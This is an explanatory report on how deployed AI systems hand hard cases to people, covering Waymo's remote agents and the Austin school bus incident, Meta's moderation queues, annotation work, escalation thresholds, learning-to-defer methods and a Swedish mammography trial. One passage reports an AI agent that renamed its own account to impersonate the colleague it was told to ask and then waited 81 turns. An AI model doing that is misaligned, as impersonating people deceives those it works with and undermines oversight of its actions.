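# Human review of edge cases in deployed AI systems: workload, consistency and reviewer wellbeing

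## What human review of hard cases is

Human review of hard cases means passing to a person the decisions that an automated system cannot settle by itself. Driverless car companies, social media platforms and firms that prepare AI training data all rely on it. In driverless cars and on social media, software handles most cases alone, and people handle the rest, usually from a desk far away and often within seconds.

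Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the American robotaxi company's description of its support staff, gives the example of a driverless taxi that comes to a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The cones close a lane, but it is not clear which one. The car sends a question to an agent, who can watch and rewind live video from its exterior cameras and look at a three-dimensional drawing of what the car's software has detected. The agent says which lane is closed. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and it controls the driving throughout. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives much the same example, an "unusual road closure", for the driverless trucks of his company, Aurora.

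On social media, the doubtful item is a post. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes an example in *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). In May 2025, a user in Ireland posted a video on Instagram, which Meta owns, condemning a racist incident in the street. Another user replied about wanting things to "blow up" and used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Meta uses classifiers, programs that sort posts by whether they break its rules. The classifier could not confidently identify the comment's language, which was English, so it took no action. Sixty-two people reported the comment, but their reports did not get priority for human review. The case reached a reviewer on appeal, and the comment stayed up. Meta removed it in July 2025, after the Board had taken up the case.

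The journalist Josh Dzieza signed up to label clothing in photographs for Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Some of the photographs were mirror selfies, and it was unclear whether to label the reflected clothes. He had to label them, he said in Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, because a person knows that nobody can wear a reflection, but to the model it is all pixels. He also had to label clothes in any magazine in the picture. His instructions ran to 43 pages, according to Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023).

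The cones, the comment and the mirror are all edge cases, which an automated system cannot settle with enough confidence because they are rare, ambiguous or outside what its makers built it for. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study of data annotation for autonomous driving, adds the criterion that people find such cases hard to label consistently using standard guidelines. A reviewer is anyone who settles edge cases. Remote assistance agents advise driverless vehicles without steering or braking them, moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and annotators label the data that developers use to train and test models.

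Escalation means passing a case from software to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior one. Software often escalates cases based on a confidence score, a model's numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right or how likely an item is to break a rule. A platform might remove a post that scores 0.98 for nudity, leave up one that scores 0.03, and send one that scores 0.6 to a moderator.

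### The path of a case

A hard case usually passes through five steps:

1. The system meets a case that it cannot settle.
2. The software, or a user's complaint, sends the case to a person.
3. The case waits until a reviewer is free.
4. A reviewer examines it and answers.
5. The answer takes effect, and may become training data for later versions of the system.

Annotation can start before the model that will learn from the labels exists. Dzieza was given mirror selfies to label because a client needed the labels, not because a model had referred them for human review.

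An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how quickly a case can move from the first step of review to the point where the answer takes effect. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus in those conditions. The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". According to the preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had stopped correctly, then drove past the extended stop arms after receiving the wrong answer. There was no crash, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause of the incident.

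Platforms divide the same path among several pieces of software. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a review team. Each reviewer has a queue, and Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as a typical reason for a post to be in it, because the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack, depending on the relationship.

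Waiting times differ greatly between the two settings. Meta ranks the posts in its queues so that reviewers see the potentially most harmful first, and a post with a low rank may never be reviewed. No one reviewed the reports about the Irish comment until someone appealed. Agents answer a car's questions within seconds, but Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter released together with Interiano's that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent replies. The car may also reject the agent's advice.

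The last step is to reuse the reviewer's answer. Meta's moderators mark which policy a post violates, and the company uses those marks to improve its detection models, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A mistake can therefore affect the models after the case is closed. This is the main danger for annotators, whose answers are training data from the start. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a case study of six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, sorted the errors in driving data into 18 types, including wrong labels, missing edge cases, ambiguous instructions and disagreement between annotators.

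### Errors and the timing of review

A false positive occurs when a system or reviewer finds a violation or hazard that is not there, and a false negative occurs when they miss one that is. The agent's answer in Austin and the decision to leave the Irish comment up were both false negatives. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) collects five false positives from five countries. In one, Meta took down a clip in which a Greek drag performer applied a slur to themselves. In another, it took down a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste insult that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Meta's rules allow both uses, and the company restored all five posts after the Board raised them.

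Reducing wrongful removals tends to increase missed violations, and vice versa. Meta told the Oversight Board that its classifiers prioritize removing explicit hate speech to limit wrongful removals. Classifiers set up this way can miss less explicit content, such as an insult written in emojis.

The consequences of an error depend partly on when a person reviews the case. Review before the action causes delay, as when a moderator checks a post before publication or a car stands still until an agent has answered. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, most moderation happens afterwards, typically because somebody has complained. People can then see harmful content before it is reviewed. In the other half of the emoji decision, a Brazilian post that compared Black footballers to monkeys drew more than 22,000 views, and a routing fault sent it to a reviewer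 who did not know Portuguese. Meta has moved further towards review after the fact. Its software used to remove hateful posts on detection, but since January 2025 Meta has generally removed them only after a report from a user or a partner organisation.

Continuous monitoring differs from reviewing hard cases because the person watches the system the whole time and has to notice problems unprompted, as the specialists behind the wheel of Waymo's test cars do. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote agents respond only to specific requests, which helps explain how about 70 agents on duty could serve a fleet of 3,000 cars.

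### Why hard cases persist

Better models need less help with the same work. McNamara wrote that improvements to Waymo's software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. But companies give better systems more work. If requests per mile fall by half while the fleet drives four times as far, the agents receive twice as many requests.

New conditions also bring new kinds of case. Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways, where misreading a row of cones is far more dangerous than on a city street. In June 2026 the company reported that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November, and that the state restricted its freeway driving six days later. Waymo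 then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

Rules also change. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Raising the threshold immediately changes which posts the software decides without human review, even though the posts and the model's ability to classify them stay the same. Users adapt too. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* mentions evolving slang and coded language for drug sales among the things its systems have to keep up with.

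Some questions have no agreed answer for a model to learn. When the Oversight Board looked at the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji on Facebook and on Instagram, it found mostly animal videos, memes and pranks. But in discussions of Black people, some users used the emoji as an insult, others to call out racism, and others, apparently Black themselves, as a joke. Annotators of street scenes have a similar difficulty. *RE for AI in Practice* quotes a practitioner who said that "images are inherently ambiguous" and that every attempt to define edge cases turns up more exceptions. Annotators interpret even an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object differently. The mirror selfie has a correct label only because someone at the client, or at Scale AI, chose one. A stronger model could apply that choice more reliably, but someone would still have to make it.

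### How the work came to notice

For a long time few people outside the industry knew that this work existed. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, credit Sarah Roberts with the longest record of academic research on its emotional toll, and with the term "commercial content moderation" for moderation on an industrial scale. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri widened the subject to "ghost work", the unseen labour behind online services, including the annotation that AI systems need. They called the tasks that still required people AI's "last mile". The journalist Casey Newton interviewed more than 100 moderators, and many readers wrote to him that they had assumed moderation was fully automatic. In 2023 Dzieza's reporting showed readers the similarly hidden work of annotators. In 2025 the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity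 published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for.

Remote assistance came under public scrutiny last. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results on 31 March. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Markey's staff treat that frequency as a measure of how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that the raw count means little, because its cars send questions even when they could proceed with confidence. Both points have some force, but outsiders cannot check either without the figures. The size of the moderation workforce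 is also uncertain. Steiger and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100,000 paid moderators worldwide, while OSHwiki notes that no official count exists, partly because labour surveys have no occupational code for the job.

Researchers and workers describe three main problems. The first is workload. Moderators often have seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a day, and cases the staff cannot get to have to wait or go unreviewed. The second is inconsistency, since two reviewers can decide the same case differently, as Meta's moderators and its own experts did with the Irish comment. The third is harm to reviewers, especially those whose job is to look at violence and abuse. In some surveys, between a quarter and a half of moderators have scores that indicate depression or marked psychological distress.

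## How a system decides which cases go to a person

The simplest rule for escalation uses two thresholds on the confidence score. The software acts alone on posts that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a moderator decides the rest. The best place to set the thresholds depends on how much harm mistakes do and how much reviews cost.

### Setting the band from costs

Suppose that leaving up a harmful post carries a loss of 10, removing a harmless one a loss of 2, and a review a loss of 0.5. Only the ratios matter, so the unit can be anything. If a post has probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 10p for leaving it up and 2(1 − p) for removing it. Sending it to a reviewer who is always right carries a loss of 0.5 whatever p is.

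Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when p is above 0.05 (10p > 0.5), and a lower expected loss than removal when p is below 0.75 (2(1 − p) > 0.5). Posts with p between 0.05 and 0.75 should go to a reviewer. Without any reviewers, the software should leave posts up when p is below about 0.17, where 10p equals 2(1 − p), and remove them when p is above it.

This is a form of Chow's rule. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. The basic version treats all errors as equally bad, and the program declines whenever the probability of its best answer falls below a fixed level.

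Reviewers make mistakes, so Singh and colleagues add the expected cost of those mistakes to the review fee. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, a review costs 0.5 + 0.1 × (10p + 2(1 − p)), or 0.7 + 0.8p. Solving the two comparisons again with this cost gives a review band from about p = 0.08 to p = 0.46.

| Probability of harm | Leave up | Remove | Perfect review | Review with 10% errors | Cheapest with the fallible reviewer |
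|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Leave up |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | Review |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.94 | Review |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.18 | Remove |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.42 | Remove |

The upper edge of the band of cases sent to a reviewer moves much further than the lower one. A post with a 60% chance of being harmful is risky to give to a fallible reviewer, who may leave it up and cause a loss of 10, while automatic removal risks a loss of only 2. The band keeps shrinking as the reviewer's error rate rises, and it disappears when that rate reaches 35%.

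The thresholds also reflect policy. If the platform raises the penalty it assigns to a wrongful removal from 2 to 5, the upper edge for a perfect reviewer rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Meta made this kind of change in January 2025 when it decided to require much higher confidence before removing content, whether or not it assigned numerical penalties.

The calculation treats the score as a true probability. A model is calibrated if, among posts that it scores at 0.04, about 4 in 100 are harmful. If the real figure is 20 in 100, the software leaves those posts up at an expected cost of 2 each, when a review would have cost 0.5. The calculation also assigns every review the same cost, although a long queue adds the cost of delay. The software also has to treat uncertainty as a reason to escalate, which Meta's classifier did not do with the Irish emoji comment.

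### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence does not account for who will review the case. The Brazilian post about Black footballers went to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese, and no setting of the two thresholds could have prevented that. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, the system also estimates when the reviewer is likely to be wrong.

For each case, the system estimates the probability that its own answer is right and the probability that each available reviewer would be right. The case goes to whichever has the highest probability. If the system has a 70% chance of being right, one reviewer 65% and another 90%, the second reviewer gets the case. If that reviewer is off duty, the system should decide, even though its confidence is low.

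The estimates have to come from records of past decisions, which are usually sparse. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out that existing methods for teams of reviewers assumed that every reviewer had judged every training case, when usually only one or a few have. These methods also had no limit on workload, so if one reviewer was better than the others on every case, the best assignment was to send that person all of them.

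The DeCCaF system has three parts. A classifier estimates whether a case is fraud. A second model, trained on one human decision per case, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, to get the best expected result without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. An analyst who is good at two kinds of case may therefore get only the kind that colleagues handle badly.

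Alves and colleagues also trained the classifier separately from the model of the analysts. Some earlier methods train the two together, so that the classifier specialises in the cases it will decide itself. Alves and colleagues argue that joint training is fragile because, if analysts are absent, the classifier has to decide the cases it never learned to handle.

The test of DeCCaF used synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided the alerts among nine simulated analysts and the classifier. On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one scenario with middling costs, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF clearly beat the earlier method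 in five of six scenarios but did no better than random assignment in the sixth.

The main reservation is that the analysts were simulated. The researchers generated their mistakes with a formula based on the features of each application, and a model can learn a formula more easily than the habits of tired or distracted people. Even so, when false positives were given the least weight, the model of the analysts could not reliably predict who would be right. The classifier also handled only about a tenth of the alerts in the tests, far less than a company would normally automate.

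*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) notes that most methods for deferring cases to people treat a reviewer's accuracy as constant. It instead models accuracy as rising while the reviewer warms up and then falling with fatigue, so each escalation affects how well the reviewer will handle the next one. Most systems also learn who is good at what from old data, before deployment. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that keeps learning during use while respecting each reviewer's long-run capacity.

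### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about errors without requiring calibrated scores. The system produces a set of sufficiently plausible answers instead of a single answer. For a post, the set can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it sends the case to a person.

The developers first run the model on labelled cases that they kept out of training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, then find the cutoff that about 90% of these scores stay below. For a new case, the system scores each possible label the same way and keeps those with scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the labels it keeps include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

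The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the system gets most of a rare class wrong. If 20 posts in 1,000 are harmful, a system can miss all 20 and still be right 98% of the time. Calculating a separate cutoff for each class, which researchers call Mondrian conformal prediction, makes the guarantee apply to harmful and harmless posts separately.

Singh and colleagues compared a single cutoff with a separate cutoff for each class on 15 public datasets, including credit card fraud, hospital readmissions and failures in truck components. They combined seven kinds of model with three ways of calibrating scores and ran each combination ten times on each dataset, for 3,150 runs in total. The sets of possible labels included the correct one for 30.5% of the rare cases with a single cutoff and 92.2% with a cutoff for each class, but the second method sent 38.3% of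 all cases to a person.

The benchmark also assigned a penalty of 10 to a missed rare case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. A version of the method that controls this penalty averaged 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a single threshold tuned to the same penalties. That threshold never sent anything to a person, so part of the reduction comes from having reviewers. The method also had a lower penalty than a rule that escalated whenever confidence was low, which is the closer comparison.

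In the truck data, where 1.7% of records were failures, the single cutoff covered under 1% of failures with some models, while the class-specific version covered 89.8%. Adding the cost rule sent 34.1% of cases to technicians and reduced the expected cost of breakdowns by 65.3% compared with the tuned threshold.

No real reviewers took part, and the main cost figures assume a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Singh and colleagues calculate that there would still be savings as long as reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of cases. The datasets are all tables of numbers and categories, without images or free text. A more basic limit for edge cases is that the guarantee holds only when new cases resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs. A new slang term or an unfamiliar road layout may resemble none of them. An empty set can catch some of these cases, but only if the model gives a low probability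 to every answer.

### Why equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

All these rules depend on how well a system separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is different from how often it is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. Most of the team work at Scale AI, the company Dzieza labelled clothing for.

Researchers gave 16 AI agents 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts with confidence above a threshold stood, and the other cases went to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

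The system's overall reliability is the average of the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the reviewers' accuracy, weighted by the share of cases each handles. Chatrath and colleagues required this average to be at least 76%, with a statistical margin for chance.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the thresholds and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Claude Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The gap arose because Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct one higher confidence 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 60%, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The published figures imply that about 84% of the verdicts Claude Sonnet 5 did not send to a person were right, compared with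 78% for GPT-5.4.

The exact gap between the two calls for some caution, because an agent can only use thresholds at confidence levels it states. Some agents therefore overshoot the target and send more cases than they need to. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, yet it needed 61.9% review and MiniMax-M3 only 33.9%. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

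The clinicians were also hypothetical. Chatrath and colleagues assumed they would be right 90% of the time, then calculated how far that figure could fall before an arrangement failed. Claude Sonnet 5 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed about 81%. Better routing therefore reduced both the reviewers' workload and the accuracy required of them.

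### A field test in breast screening

The best evidence from real use comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A randomised trial compared this practice with routing by an AI risk score in 105,934 women screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its effect on workload.

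The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher. They were told to display these marks only after reading the images themselves. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination, as usual.

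Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765). They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scores were in the highest range, although they had been instructed to recall them unless the finding was obviously false.

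A screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

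The trial is strong evidence that a risk score can direct reviewers' limited attention. It is weaker evidence for letting software decide alone, because a radiologist still read every examination. It also cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* notes that the trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

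### Confident errors and random audits

Every rule so far fails to send a case to a person when the model is wrong but its score is high. Such errors are common in some settings. Each of the 16 medical agents got between 16% and 26% of its verdicts wrong in the half of cases where it stated the highest confidence. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no threshold could separate the mistakes in those cases from the correct answers.

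Confident errors occur in breast screening too. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) examined 1,254 cancers and found that an AI system had given 26 of them the lowest of its ten risk scores. Radiologists had found three of these at screening, and the other 23 were diagnosed later as interval cancers.

A better model may not help with cases that people also miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a mammography model. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one.

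AI agents on multi-step tasks can also continue without asking for help despite evidence that they have made an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In an example from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

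*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn from reviewers' answers during use. These systems get answers only for the cases they escalate. If a moderation system wrongly leaves up a new kind of insult with high confidence, no reviewer corrects it, and the next version may learn nothing about the insult. A system's scores can also drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that researchers had to reset the threshold for Google's mammography model when they ran it on live cases at 12 British sites, because the data differed too much from the earlier test data.

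In a random audit, the software sends reviewers a random sample of the cases it has already decided, including those with extreme scores. Because the sample is random, its error rate is an estimate of the error rate in all automatic decisions. The corrected cases can also go into the training data.

Auditing takes more work per error found when errors are rare. In the medical study, where roughly a fifth of the high-confidence verdicts were wrong, auditing 100 of them would turn up about 20 errors. A hypothetical platform might automatically leave up a million posts a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Auditing 1% of them would take 10,000 reviews. At 30 seconds each, reviewers would spend 83 hours, or more than ten full shifts, to find about ten harmful posts. Finding only ten would also leave the estimate imprecise, since the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000.

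With the earlier figures, the audit costs 5,000 and prevents harm worth 100. It is worth doing only for the information, since the thresholds exist to keep such posts away from reviewers. If reviewers wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts, the audit also produces about 1,000 false alarms alongside the ten real errors, and someone has to check them all again, which adds to the cost.

A platform can reduce the review workload by sampling more heavily where errors would do the most damage, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sample. Every kind of case still needs some chance of selection, or errors in the excluded kinds will go undetected. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every low-score examination rather than a sample. Those single readings made up about four-fifths of the reading that remained.

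A system can also use random cases to check its reviewers. Alves and colleagues warn that a system like DeCCaF may give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make that analyst's record look worse than a weaker colleague's. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare analysts fairly and to update the model of how each one makes mistakes.

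## How remote assistance works in driverless cars

Waymo's cars sometimes send questions to remote agents when they could proceed without help. They escalate more freely than a fraud detector that follows a cost rule, which refers an application for review only when the review is worth the cost. An unneeded question has little effect on the car, but it can still take up an agent's time.

The reasons cars need remote help change as the software improves. Motional, a robotaxi developer whose agents work in Las Vegas, told Markey that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles. Its cars have since become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, and the share is now about 6%. Motional gave no totals, so the number of sessions about everything else may have risen or fallen.

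### From question to answer

Waymo's software assigns each request to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of task. Simple tasks include checking whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean, while harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. The most senior agents form an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with crashes, police officers, passengers and towing. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

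Waymo's agents see the car's surroundings, and those at Zoox, another robotaxi company, also see what the car intends to do next.

The simplest answer an agent can give is yes or no. For questions about road layout, the agent can mark a lane as closed, which changes the car's path indirectly, or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the agent proposes a path. In one example from Waymo, its car and a truck were in each other's way on a narrow street. The software normally keeps the car off private driveways, but with an agent's guidance the car made enough room for the truck to get through.

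A Motional car can stop and send a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents also approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Approving a plan is probably quicker than creating one, but it exposes the agent to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

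The car checks the agent's advice before acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. This check works well for paths, because the sensors can detect whether a path is clear. It is much weaker for questions about how to interpret a scene. If the software requests help because it cannot determine whether a bus has its signals on, it may have no reliable way to check the agent's answer.

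### What the car does while it waits

The average time from a Waymo car's request to the agent's answer is "a matter of seconds". If the scene changes while the car waits, for instance because a van blocking the lane drives off, the car may no longer need the answer.

McNamara's claim that the vast majority of requests end this way is plausible for a system that sends questions early, but he gave no percentage. The claim also doesn't show how much the remaining answers matter. Markey had asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, but Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

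Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during a remote assistance session. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car may stop if its software selects that as the safest option, even after an agent has answered. The car can often set off again by itself. If it can't, Waymo sends roadside staff to drive it away.

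### The school bus in Austin

The most detailed public account of a wrong answer is the NTSB's preliminary report on the Austin school bus. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, the bus was standing in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The empty Waymo car approached in the left eastbound lane and was the first vehicle to stop.

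Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. A fourth passed to the right of the Waymo car before the agent answered the car's query. After the agent answered incorrectly, the Waymo car drove on, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally during that stop.

The report does not explain the agent's mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because the bus was displaying its signals before the car sent the question and still had its stop arms out after the reply. The agent was in Michigan, so the case is also a poor example of the risks of overseas staff. Markey's office has a stronger point when it asks why the car followed unsafe advice, since all seven companies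 it questioned had said that their software would ignore such advice.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. By January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The agent's answer on 12 January cannot explain all of them, because the NTSB's account describes a question to remote assistance only in that case, where the car had stopped correctly by itself.

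Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he estimates that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. He adds that the school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and that the company refused.

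The NTSB has since added to its investigation a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can then recommend changes but cannot order them.

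### Whether the agent is driving

Waymo says it has no remote drivers. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, it said that its agents give guidance, that their information is "just one additional input", and that the car is always in charge of the "dynamic driving task". The industry uses that term for the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road and responding to it.

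Koopman answered these statements the next day in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that being in charge of a task is different from doing all of it. In his view, a person who tells the car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, and he says such an answer featured in a reported Waymo mishap. Similarly, an accelerator pedal is only one of many inputs to a modern car's computer, yet the person pressing it is a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 during a session, which lasts a few tens of seconds, so a human driver would be responsible for supervising it during that time. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, which means they need no human driver within set areas and conditions.

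Koopman also challenged Waymo to put in writing that its remote assistants were not drivers. McNamara's letter of 17 February came close, stating that Waymo does not use remote drivers and that its agents do not "directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". It also cites a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined whether the agents' work was remote assistance or remote driving. According to Waymo, the auditors found that its practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance.

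The two sides disagree more about what to call the agents' work than about what it involves. The Level 2 label fits poorly, because a Level 2 driver has to supervise the car continuously, while Waymo's agents see a car only when it sends a request. But Koopman is right that agents do part of a driver's work. Recognising a school bus's signals is part of driving, and in Austin the car moved off after a person misjudged them. Waymo's distinction matters for sudden dangers, because the car brakes or swerves without its agents, whose job does not include preventing collisions.

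Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote control. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. In February the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

### What 70 agents for 3,000 cars means

In February 2026, Waymo had one agent on duty for every 43 cars. Agents do not watch the cars, and some of the fleet is parked or charging at any moment, so the ratio does not mean that each agent monitors 43 cars. About half of the company's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan.

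Workload depends on how often requests arrive and how long each takes. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles and 34 rides. Waymo does not publish the number of requests per mile, but a few hypothetical rates show how much it affects workload. Utilisation is the share of agents' working capacity that requests take up.

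| Miles between requests | Requests per agent per hour | Utilisation at 15 seconds each | Utilisation at 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 28% | 113% |
| 20 | 17 | 7% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1% | 6% |

The same 70 agents could be almost idle or unable to keep up. Averages also hide peaks in demand. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, but a single event can affect many cars at once. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, reports that a power cut stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars in San Francisco in December 2025. Some agents may also be unable to take a request because they lack the right certificate or are busy with a crash.

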